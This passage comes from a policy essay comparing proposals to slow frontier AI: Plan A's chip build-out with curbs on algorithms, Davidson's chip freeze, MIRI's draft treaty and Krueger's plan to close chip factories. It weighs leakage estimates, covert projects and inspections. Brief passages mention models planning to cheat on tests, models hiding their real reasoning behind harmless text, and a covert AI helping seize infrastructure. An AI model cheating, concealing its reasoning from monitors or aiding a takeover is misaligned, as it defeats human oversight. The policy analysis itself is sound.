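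A bigger legal stock also makes a small hidden one harder to notice. At the start, the covert project's 3 units are about 2.9 percent of the example's total compute. After the build-out, they are 0.3 percent. To rule out a covert project of that size, inspectors must now account for more than 99.7 percent of the total, up from 97.1 percent. The authors recognize that the burden on inspectors grows with the number of chips and treat it as a limit on how many the countries should build.

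The example makes algorithms look worse than they may be, because it assumes that the whole gain leaks and works equally well at every scale. If the new method works less well at small scale and only doubles a small project's efficiency, the covert project ends up with 6 units instead of 30. That gain is still permanent, whereas the chip build-out gave the covert project nothing.

### Paying for readable reasoning

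Plan A also calls for more chips so that developers can accept a safety tax, which is the extra compute or lost capability that comes with using a safer method.

Their main example is how models reason. Before answering, current reasoning models write out intermediate steps in ordinary text, called a chain of thought. A person or another AI can read this text and may notice, for instance, that the model is planning to cheat on a test. But turning each step into words discards information. A model could pass long lists of numbers, called vectors, from one step to the next instead of text. This method, which researchers call "neuralese," might be more efficient, but nobody could read the vectors directly.

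A company in a race has a reason to switch to neuralese even if its researchers would rather not, since a competitor may switch first. Under a deal, all companies could forgo neuralese and make up for the lost efficiency with more chips.

Suppose that a model reasoning in text needs four times as much compute as an equally capable one using neuralese. Legal projects that use text and have 100 units of compute would get only as far as a neuralese project with 25. If they first expand to 1,000 units, they get as far as a neuralese project with 250. The added compute lets them keep using text and still make progress. They don't have to develop neuralese, so no covert project can copy it from them.

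One author argues that this matters more than the length of the slowdown. Five years in which companies put a large share of their resources into safety and use capable AIs for safety research could reduce the danger more than ten years of waiting with less capable AI. Safety research done on early systems may not carry over to later ones. The author says that if a long pause had come before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, researchers would have spent it studying systems that the field later abandoned.

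The safety tax is a good reason to have more chips than the least safe method would need, but it doesn't determine how many more. If reasoning in text takes four times as much compute as reasoning in neuralese, fourfold growth in compute covers the whole tax, and any growth beyond that goes toward more capability. The tax improves safety only if the text accurately records how the model reached its answer. A model that wrote harmless text while doing its real reasoning elsewhere would use just as much compute.

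A company could also redirect the compute it spends on a tax. If the deal ended, it could drop the readable method and use all its chips for an efficient one, if it knew of one or could quickly invent one. The chips would then add to the overhang that worries Davidson.

### Why publish what cannot be recalled?

Plan A argues that leaked algorithms are dangerous, but it also proposes publishing nearly all algorithms. It calls this policy total research transparency, and *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as the "beating heart" of the plan's system of regulation.

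Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would do all frontier research in special data centers and handle customer requests in others. Anyone who asked could see the research centers' code, methods and records of experiments. Members of the public could also buy computing time there and run their own experiments on unfinished models. Weights, some training data and a few other sensitive details would stay inside, where no human could view them directly.

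To keep anyone from smuggling weights out with the published material, the research centers would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief using the whole channel would need 58 days to extract a five-terabyte file, enough for a model with five trillion parameters at one byte each. Astral Codex Ten says that extraction over the network would take decades. About 630 terabytes could leave in two decades at one megabyte per second, so that would be true only if the models were much larger, the channel were slower, or the thief could use only a small fraction of it. The limit would not contain algorithms, which are small enough to pass through in seconds.

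The authors accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Regulators would have to decide which methods to ban and whether a company has shown that its next model is safe. At present, the experts who know the most about a new model work for the company that made it, so they have an interest in the outcome. If the evidence were public, academics and competitors could look for mistakes. The authors also expect publication to make abuses of power harder, because a company or government that trained a model to be secretly loyal to it would leave a public record of doing so.

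They think publication would also slow algorithmic research. A company now invests in better algorithms partly because it can keep them from competitors, and this incentive would mostly disappear if everyone could see the results at once. For example, a company that adopted neuralese would lose the ability to monitor its own model, while its rivals would immediately share the advantage.

That effect is doubtful, because a company that has a new method running first may profit before others can adopt it, and many researchers want to publish their discoveries and would work harder if they could. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation, because transparency would not slow it enough. Published methods could also help people improve the open-weight models already on their computers.

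Keeping research secret from the public, though, would not keep it from the US and Chinese governments, which are the most likely to run a large covert project and the best able to misuse the research. Under any verified deal, their inspectors would be inside the research centers. The Transparency Plan predicts that people who regularly go in and out would almost certainly tell their governments about most of the algorithms. To prevent this, the countries would have to keep researchers and inspectors inside a site sealed off from the outside world and trust them to supervise the research alone.

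The plan therefore protects against leaks mainly by discouraging new algorithms. This means its preference for chips depends partly on its preference for openness. A government willing and able to isolate its researchers would have less reason to fear algorithmic progress.

### How much would leak

The Transparency Plan compares three levels of secrecy at which research could continue and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each. Under total research transparency, companies publish nearly everything except weights and some data, and about 67 percent would leak. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a security boundary but can go home, inspectors release edited reports, and about 47 percent would leak. Under algorithmic security, nobody inside may leave or communicate, except to send finished models to the data centers that serve customers, and about 14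 percent would leak.

One of the plan's authors has used these figures to estimate how much of all progress in capability covert projects could use. The results are 38, 24 and 7 percent. The calculation assumes that half of the progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. Progress from algorithms leaks when people learn the methods. Progress from compute can leak only if someone steals the weights, which carry the benefit of the chips that trained them. So

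leaked progress = (algorithms' share × fraction of algorithms leaked) + (compute's share × fraction of weights leaked)

The author assumes that security protects 90 percent of weights under total research transparency, 99 percent under filtered transparency and 99.9 percent under algorithmic security. That gives

- 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.385, which the author gives as 38 percent
- 0.5 × 0.47 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.24
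- 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0705, or about 7 percent

The author's table labels the 67, 47 and 14 percent as progress "defended," but this must be a mistake. If the label were right, algorithmic security would leak 86 percent of algorithms and total research transparency only 33 percent, so isolating researchers would spread their ideas more widely than publishing them. The totals would also be wrong. The Transparency Plan labels the same three figures as leaked.

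| Secrecy regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | All progress usable by covert projects | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The last column is the same author's estimate of how much of the information that matters for safety decisions would reach the wider world. Going from full publication to full secrecy would cut leakage by 31 percentage points, but the wider world would see none of that information.

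The Transparency Plan calls its estimates very rough, says it was not written by security experts, and invites such experts to make their own. The formula also leaves out that a thief who steals a model benefits from the algorithms that went into it, even without learning what they were. Counting that benefit could add up to about two points to the first total.

The formula is more useful for estimating the effect of steering progress toward chips. The even split between algorithms and compute is an assumption, and Plan A aims for compute to supply the majority. If regulators held algorithms to a quarter of all progress, leakage under total research transparency would be 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.24, the same as under filtered transparency with an even split. On these numbers, a government could get the security benefit of filtering without hiding anything more from the public. If algorithms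 supplied three quarters of the progress, leakage under total transparency would rise to 0.53.

The calculation depends on weights being much easier to protect than algorithms. If half of the weights leaked, reducing algorithms' share of progress from a half to a quarter would lower leakage only from about 59 to 54 percent. A country that relies on chips for progress must therefore also guard the models it trains on them well.

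### The odds and the calendar

The author who made the leakage calculation also estimated the chance of a great future for humanity. The estimate is 95 percent after ten years of Plan A, if the plan is executed well and follows the path in the story. It is 50 percent after a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute limits, with no exception for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown.

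These numbers are one person's judgment, and nobody has measured anything that could confirm them. They are also weak evidence about whether to limit chips or algorithms, because the 45-point gap between the two slowdowns comes from assuming a skillful government in one case and a clumsy one in the other. A skillful government that limited compute could also make exceptions for safety research.

The 95 percent also applies only if the deal follows its path for ten years, and another of the plan's authors estimates about a 50 percent chance that it would break down or seriously degrade in that time. If every such failure left the world with the 20 percent chance it has without a slowdown, the overall odds would be ½ × 95 + ½ × 20 = 57.5 percent. Some failures would be milder than that, but others could be worse because the world would have more chips than if it had never slowed down.

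The authors think covert projects are less likely than a breakdown of the deal to ruin the plan. A team member writing under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* gave a covert project about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert AI undetected before 2040. One author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the legal projects, or is about to, at around 20 percent. Chip-led progress helps against covert projects but makes a breakdown more dangerous if the chips survive, so it reduces the smaller risk and may increase the larger one. The authors therefore propose mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy or disable the other's new data centers. Without it, their estimates would count against building the chips.

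Timing has also become a problem since July. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), at least four of whom also wrote Plan A, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in a report that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI had caused most of the acceleration.

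In the story, the deal begins in 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is roughly where Plan A's capability ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s. If that happens, the deal would have to bring capability back down, and a ban on new algorithms can't do that because the laboratories would already know how to build such systems. The forecasters think China could probably steal the training recipe, and maybe the weights.

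Holding algorithms back can only delay discoveries that nobody has made yet, so it loses value with every year that research continues at full speed. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the slowdown to start sooner, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

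## The case for holding chips back and letting algorithms advance

Tom Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but would start with the opposite restriction. Writing for the research group Forethought in July 2026, he proposed that governments first ban building data centers and chip factories, then raise AI capability slowly through better software. He isn't sure which path is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't sure either.

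### What a freeze on chips would buy

Davidson's main reason is stability. Under Plan A, governments pause software around the point where AI systems could start improving themselves very quickly, but keep adding chips. He calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, those added chips would make an intelligence explosion 25 times faster. More companies and countries would also own enough chips to start one. A freeze on chips prevents that growth, so a government has less to gain from cheating and less reason to fear that a rival will cheat first.

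A freeze on chips can leave less computing power to misuse if the deal collapses, even though better software makes existing chips more powerful. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of physical compute and an efficiency of 1, and researchers could find a tenfold improvement in methods if the rules let them. Under the freeze, they find and use it, giving the laboratory 1,000 units of effective compute. Under Plan A, the laboratory reaches the same 1,000 by adding chips, and the improvement stays undiscovered or banned. If the deal then collapses, the laboratory under the freeze still has 1,000 units, while the one under Plan A can adopt the improvement and jump to 10,000. Researchers may find more improvements in either case, but under Plan A they would apply each one to ten times as many chips.

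A freeze would also roughly preserve the current balance between the US and China. Davidson notes that under Plan A, the American share of the world's AI compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while the Chinese share rises from 8 to 20 percent. China also catches up on algorithms, because all research becomes public. He fears that China could then win a race if the deal failed, and would like a version that keeps more of the American lead. A ban on new chips would preserve the lead in compute, though Davidson doesn't use this to argue for a ban, and it would also give China a reason not to sign the deal.

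### Learning to trust neuralese

Davidson concedes that growth through chips is probably safer for alignment, the task of making AI systems do what people intend. With plenty of chips, developers have enough computing power to let models reason in readable text, so they have less need for neuralese, which people can't read. He calls this advantage "a big deal."

Davidson answers that somebody will eventually have to learn how to make neuralese safe, unless the world bans it forever. Under Plan A, people build a highly capable AI that reasons in text, hand further work over to it, and let it develop neuralese. Under Davidson's alternative, people develop neuralese earlier, with help from a less capable AI, but having fewer chips around makes it easier to go slowly and to stop when something looks wrong. He thinks the choice depends on how stable a slowdown would be in a world full of unused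 computing power.

The weaker assistant could be a serious handicap. Under a freeze, a project that sticks to text can't use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency. Neuralese could then be one of the largest gains available to it. The project would be tempted to use neuralese, which nobody can read, early in the slowdown, before researchers had done much of the safety work. Regulators could forbid neuralese and allow other improvements, but they would have to judge which research is dangerous, as they would under Plan A.

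### Adding chips later, or removing them

Davidson doesn't have to settle which path is safer to recommend a starting point. His argument from option value has four steps:

1. Nobody knows yet which path is safer, but people will learn much more over time. They will find out whether each side can quickly destroy the other's data centers, whether inspectors can eliminate covert projects, and whether laboratories can develop software that covert projects can't use.
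2. A world that starts with software can easily switch to chips. If people can't be confident that neuralese models are safe, governments can allow more chips, although building them takes a while.
3. A world that starts with chips can't easily switch to software. If it turns out that nobody can destroy data centers quickly and reliably, governments would have to get rid of many data centers and factories in advance, and people would be very reluctant to do that.
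4. So governments should start with software.

This resembles Arrow and Fisher's problem of the forest, but Davidson and the AI Futures Project disagree about which choice is permanent. Plan A judges the reversibility of chips on technical grounds, while Davidson judges it on political grounds.

By the technical standard, Davidson's first step is the irreversible one, because researchers can't unlearn the algorithms they find during the software phase. If governments switch to chips after five years, they will have the new chips plus five years of new algorithms, rather than the world Plan A would have produced. Covert projects will have some of those algorithms too.

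Step 2 works only because Davidson counts adding chips as a switch, even if no one gives up the algorithms. On that definition, a world that starts with chips can also switch easily, by allowing research it used to ban. It would still have the surplus chips, just as a world that starts with algorithms would still have the leaked ones. The argument therefore depends on whether it is worse to be left with surplus chips or leaked algorithms.

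Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that each path has an even chance of turning out to be the safer one. If the world starts with software and chips would have been safer, leaked algorithms do harm L. If it starts with chips and software would have been safer, governments remove the surplus chips with probability q, at a cost of D. Otherwise the chips stay and do harm T. Starting with software is better if

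L < qD + (1 − q)T

With L = 30, D = 20 and T = 100, starting with software is better if q is below 87.5 percent, so Davidson would be right unless governments were very likely to act. If leaks are worse, so that L = 90, starting with software is better only if q is below 12.5 percent. Someone who shares his pessimism about governments can therefore still reject his conclusion if they think leaked algorithms are almost as dangerous as surplus chips.

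The option to switch is also less useful if the warning comes too late. Inspectors can practice shutting down a data center to test whether it works, but they may not learn of a leaked algorithm until a covert project has used it. Chips have a similar problem, because a deal could collapse while governments were still debating whether to remove them. Switching to chips would also be harder than "easily" suggests. A government that lost confidence in neuralese could order a halt to software progress at once, but chip factories take years to build.

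### Three answers to leaks

Davidson accepts that leakage is a big drawback of his plan. He suggests reducing it by improving information security, using scale-dependent algorithms, and pairing software with hardware that covert projects lack.

A covert project may already have enough chips to exploit a leak. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations each. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) concludes that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to be dangerous, if they aren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure covers only most of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more.

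A comment on the *Plan A* research agenda gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert project as the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, before subtracting any that inspectors find. If each chip ran at about 40 percent of its peak speed, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they would carry out 10^26 operations in about two days. Developing a model takes much more compute than the final training run, because researchers have to test their ideas first. A leaked algorithm would let a covert project skip many of those tests.

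Information security could prevent most leaks, but governments would have to seal researchers off and give up the public scrutiny that Plan A calls for. With those restrictions, by the AI Futures Project's own estimates, a slowdown that relied entirely on algorithms would leak less than a Plan A that got a quarter of its progress from published algorithms (14 percent versus 24). Davidson doesn't discuss this tradeoff.

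Security also does little to stop the two governments that run the deal from using a dangerous discovery themselves. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant proposed restricting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, much as the US restricts military radar technology. American and Chinese officials would be constantly in each other's laboratories. Another participant asked what would happen when those officials learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Each government could use it without the other knowing. The first participant replied that the main benefit of secrecy was delay, and that such a discovery would be very bad news even if only the two governments had it.

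Scale-dependent algorithms would give some protection even after a leak. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces how much memory a model needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. Its benefits weren't obvious then, but it became crucial as models grew.

The protection is only partial, because a covert project might not be very small. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer made training about 6 times as compute-efficient for runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times for runs of 10^17. The gain therefore grew almost fivefold while compute grew a hundredfold. On that trend, if a covert project had a thirtieth of a legal project's compute, a method that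 made the legal project ten times as efficient would make the covert one about three times as efficient. The covert project's 3 units in the earlier example would then become roughly 10 units of effective compute instead of 30.

Some methods depend more sharply on scale. According to Forethought, a better way of dividing compute between a model's size and its training data gave almost no advantage at 10^20 operations but gives a tenfold or greater advantage in today's largest runs. Those runs use up to about a million times as much compute, though, so the comparison is weak evidence about a project only thirty times smaller than the leaders.

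Scale-dependent algorithms would also protect Davidson's plan less than they would protect Plan A. They disadvantage a covert project because it is small compared with the legal ones. That gap widens under Plan A, since the legal projects keep growing, but stays about the same under a freeze. Laboratories would probably also discover fewer such algorithms under a freeze, because some show their value only in larger runs than anyone has tried. Thomas Larsen's *Plan A* research agenda lists how to encourage this kind of progress as an open question.

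Davidson's remaining suggestion is to design hardware and software for each other, so that the best software runs very inefficiently on a covert project's chips. This would probably slow a thief but not stop one. The thief's engineers could rewrite the code for the chips they had or use the underlying idea to build a less efficient version, and AI systems that are good at programming would make both easier.

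This answer is also hard to combine with a ban on new chips. Until someone makes specialized hardware, legal projects would be using much the same chips as covert ones. Governments could let factories replace old chips without adding to total computing power, but inspectors would have to check that nobody kept the old ones. Davidson doesn't estimate how much efficiency a thief would lose, which makes this the hardest of his answers to rely on.

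### Plan A*

Another proposal limits chips mainly to slow algorithms down. A staff member at Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong, worked on Plan A for months and described this alternative, "Plan A*", in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement. It keeps many of Plan A's policies but heavily restricts the supply of chips instead of building large numbers of data centers. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly. The staff member guessed that this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many possible futures. Someone replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with the published version.

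Davidson wants to use better software to raise capability under supervision. Plan A* treats software progress more as something that will happen anyway but that a shortage of chips can delay. The proposal therefore depends on how much algorithmic progress needs a growing supply of compute.

Past algorithmic progress seems to have depended heavily on growth in compute. Forethought reports an estimate that, as compute grew, better algorithms made training 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have made it only 155 times as efficient if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would then have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that smaller gain would have come from the transformer. If future progress is similar, better algorithms would take longer than previously thought to make a cap on training runs useless. Holding algorithms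 back while chips multiply would also be harder, because good methods are more obvious in larger runs.

The estimate covers how well models predict text, and nobody has a comparable one for reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. The estimate also describes what researchers could find at 10^18 operations. A freeze today would leave them with vastly more compute, so they might still have many large improvements to discover.

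The Lightcone staff member also didn't show a calculation for the 15 to 30 years. The *Plan A* research agenda estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion six times slower. At that rate, stretching a one-year explosion to 15 years would take a cut of about 30-fold, and to 30 years, about 80-fold. A ban on new chips doesn't cut the existing stock, so to gain decades, governments would probably also have to remove chips or stop AI researchers from using them.

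Larsen and Dean, who helped write Plan A, now propose a mild version of the latter in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They want companies to disclose how they use their compute, have independent auditors check those disclosures, and move some compute away from research on new capabilities. In their example, that research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they say governments should use that time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

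This measure is very easy to reverse. Companies and governments may find it easier to accept than destroying chips, because the chips stay intact and customers get more computing power. But a company that abandoned the cap could quickly return the same chips to research, so reallocation gains time without reducing Davidson's dry tinder.

### Surprises and enforcement

A reader replying to Davidson on Forethought's site thought starting with software would be meaningfully worse than starting with chips, partly because software is much less predictable. Governments that agree to double the number of chips know roughly what they will get, but allowing research might lead to a small improvement or, the reader's main worry, a new paradigm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning after training.

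Plan A isn't safe from such a surprise either. A LessWrong commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that an algorithmic breakthrough would have a much bigger effect in a world that had held algorithms back while building chips. Allowing research makes a breakthrough more likely, but the breakthrough is more dangerous if there is already a large stock of chips.

The reader on Forethought's site also thought software would be hard to govern, because the US and China would struggle to agree on which research is acceptable. Today's AI needs a lot of compute, which is relatively easy to control. This is a better argument for limiting chips than for Plan A, whose regulators would have to judge research and hold much of it back. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion, who wanted to dismantle the chip industry, argued that chips, factories and the machines that print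 circuits are physical objects, which governments are more likely to control competently than algorithms.

Davidson can't rely on chip limits alone, though, because he wants software to advance slowly. If existing chips are enough to start an intelligence explosion, banning new ones won't prevent it, and regulators would have to restrict algorithms from the beginning.

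## The case for stopping both

A government that has to restrict both chips and research to make a slowdown work could go further and stop AI from improving through either one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty to do this. The researchers are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned for years that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want the US and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify the halt.

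### What the draft treaty would allow

The treaty would limit the total number of operations in a training run. The last column of the table shows how long each run would take on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster anyone could keep outside a monitored site.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve it and may monitor it | A week to two years |
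| Above 10^24 | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Companies already train models above these limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train it again. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict how large a training run would produce a dangerous model, and because methods will have improved by the time a treaty takes effect. People could keep using older models, since nobody can recall published weights, but they couldn't improve them much under the separate limit on further training.

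A developer who needed approval would have to show inspectors all of its training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the training run in writing before it began.

Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a declared site. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

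Sixteen chips is far fewer than inspectors could reliably find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. To find small clusters, they propose relying on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers.

Factories could still replace old chips and make a few extra for approved uses, as long as inspectors tracked each chip. The US and China could cap yearly production. Existing chatbots would stay online. Connecting their chips with slow cables could prevent them from being used to train new models, because training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much faster links than running a finished model does.

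### Why a training limit fails on its own

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They include research restrictions because AI can improve through compute or through algorithms, so if only one were limited, AI could still improve through the other.

They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 operations would match one of today's banned runs of 10^24 in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 chips could then do the smaller run in a week without telling anybody. Reaching that point would take about two and a half years at the sixfold rate that Epoch AI estimated, or about seven if methods for small runs improve more slowly, doubling in efficiency every 13 months as Forethought reported.

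If the coalition lowered its limits every year to keep up with the threefold rate, the 16-chip limit would fall after four years to about a fifth of one chip, roughly the power of a high-end gaming computer. Governments would then have to monitor people's homes, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it could work.

Algorithms can also improve suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If progress were steady, the coalition could at least see that its limits were failing, but it might get no warning of a discovery like this. A completely different way of building AI could need so little compute that no limit on chips would prevent it.

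The treaty would also ban research into better AI chips and new ways to make them. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a data center full of them would be easier to hide.

The draft's focus on training already looks dated. In August 2025, when it was written, it wasn't clear that running existing models could advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate a substantial share of AI development, governments would also have to control how people use finished models, which is harder to verify. METR's estimate that AI has caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that a treaty signed now would need those controls from the start.

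### Keeping methods from spreading

Under the draft, a new international office would decide which research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would stay legal. Developers of medium-sized models could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the rules.

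The first argument that governments could enforce this is that few people do the most important work. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Governments could interview them, track their jobs, place auditors in risky organizations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international center founded in 1994 did with former Soviet weapons scientists.

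Those numbers are reassuring only if progress keeps depending on large companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on a different kind of AI unnoticed. Interviews with researchers would also miss research done by AI systems.

Governments and scientists have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials forbid inventors from publishing or even using their own inventions. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

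These precedents show that governments and scientists can adopt such rules but, as Scher and colleagues point out, that is not evidence that the rules would work for AI. American controls on encryption lasted until 1996, but they had failed to stop RSA from spreading in the 1970s. It is also unclear whether nuclear secrecy is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before the Supreme Court could rule.

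In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, the participant who had proposed security clearances modeled on military radar secrecy said that governments should ideally also dissolve the AI companies and make it illegal to fund AI research or train new researchers. Until then, the participant argued, any barrier between laboratories would help, because the field has advanced mainly by sharing its discoveries. Google, for example, published the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses.

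One of Plan A's authors was open to this if it had enough political support, but worried that it would harm free speech and public understanding. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues in its subtitle that publishing could let people learn what is scary and stop doing it. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan welcomed its openness, arguing that the public can't follow what is happening in AI unless the science is open and reproducible.

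The advocate of secrecy replied that the public mostly needs to understand enough to demand a halt. In the advocate's view, plenty of people understood the danger 20 years ago, and another research paper is unlikely to persuade those who still doubt it. This answer works better for a full halt than for a slowdown. If companies are barred from training new models, outsiders have fewer safety claims to check, but they still need some way to tell whether the officials who classify research are hiding mistakes.

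Secrecy protects least against the governments that enforce it, since either could secretly use a discovery that both had seen. The participant who raised this problem thought a government would need much more conviction to refrain from using such a method while a rival might be using it than to sign a deal. The advocate of secrecy put the chance of human extinction within three years at 95 percent even if only the two governments had the method.

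Under MIRI's draft, a researcher who stumbled on a dangerous method would report it to a national agency, which would pass it to the international office. That office would have to give the US and China everything it receives, unfiltered, so a discovery made in France could reach the two governments best able to exploit it. The rule exists because neither country would trust an organization that kept information from it. Without the rule, the treaty could lose its two essential members.

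### Closing the factories

Scher and colleagues considered destroying AI chips but decided against it because they expect inspections to work and because people benefit from existing AI. They admit that keeping the chips shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country that abandons the treaty would need to build superintelligence. If the chips and their supply chain were gone, a country might need a decade or more just to build the infrastructure.

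David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, instead proposed in April 2026 an international agreement to remove advanced AI chips and close the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay a generous price to anyone who handed in an unregistered chip.

Krueger's main argument is that people wrongly assume they must choose between uncontrolled AI and a government that watches everyone. Small groups can't make advanced chips at home. Production depends on TSMC, ASML and the German company Zeiss, which makes the lenses for ASML's machines. According to Krueger, no single TSMC employee knows how to make the chips, which has helped the company resist Chinese espionage. Governments might have to monitor former industry workers, but not the whole population.

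A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested going one step further back by destroying the equipment that makes the printing machines and dispersing the teams that know how to use it all. The participant guessed that if the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. They could use that time to negotiate a new agreement.

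Nobody has tested that guess, but CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that chip production has become a binding constraint on AI because adding manufacturing capacity takes years, even with enormous demand. Rebuilding the industry without the machines or the teams should take longer. But a government that believed its rival was rebuilding might spend far more than any company would.

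A ban on AI chips is complicated by the fact that the same factories can make chips for phones and laptops. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little besides AI if chip technology went back a decade, since phones and laptops have hardly improved lately. But if governments kept the factories open to make phone chips, a country could switch them back to AI chips much sooner than in 10 or 20 years. If governments closed all the factories, they would have to persuade the public to accept worse computers because of a danger that many people doubt. Older factories could also make slower AI chips, so a thorough ban would have to cover much of the computer industry.

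Krueger warns that the proposal becomes less effective every year as more countries learn to make advanced chips, more chips end up in places governments don't know about, and better open-weight models make each of those chips more dangerous.

### What a hidden chip is worth when chips are scarce

A member of Plan A's team replied on LessWrong that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but could make covert projects more dangerous. Suppose a country hides 100,000 chips. If legal projects have 10 million, they could probably stay ahead of the covert project, which would be a hundredth of their size. The covert project would be the largest AI project in the world if legal projects had no chips.

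In the team member's example, by 2040 people have learned to live without advanced chips, and talks about restarting AI drag on without agreement. Meanwhile the covert project has made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and is a few years from automating AI research.

The proposal's defender answered that hidden chips would break and the project couldn't replace them. Those failures would help, but better algorithms could easily outweigh them. If 10 percent of the chips failed each year, about 35,000 would remain after ten years. With algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient, those chips could do as much as 350,000 to 3.5 million chips running the original algorithms. Wear would matter more if most chips failed within about five years, as the defender believed.

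The defender also thought governments would be unlikely to cheat. Countries that had just blown up their own chip factories would obviously be serious, and spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of discovering a covert project, which would probably then be bombed. A secretly built AI would also have less to take over. Under Plan A, it could help a country seize the large numbers of legal data centers, robots and drones that already exist. If those didn't exist, it would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice.

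Another participant doubted that fear of AI would prevent cheating, because whatever limit the US and China agree on, each gains an advantage by secretly going slightly beyond it. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog added that China could benefit from signing Plan A and cheating even if its covert project never won, because the deal would slow America down. A full halt would increase that benefit, since America's legal projects would stop improving.

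Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. Scarcity makes a hidden stock of chips more valuable relative to everyone else's, but it does not make those chips faster, and it removes much of what a covert AI could use to gain power. Scarcity does more harm if governments need their own advanced AI to defend against a covert project, and less if spies and bombs would be enough.

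Inspections would matter a great deal in either case, and MIRI's draft treaty has a gap in its inspection procedure. Inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously. The US and China would be the council's first members, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each could still monitor the other with satellites and spies, but formal inspections would be weakest against the two countries most able to hide a large project.

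### What remains if the halt ends

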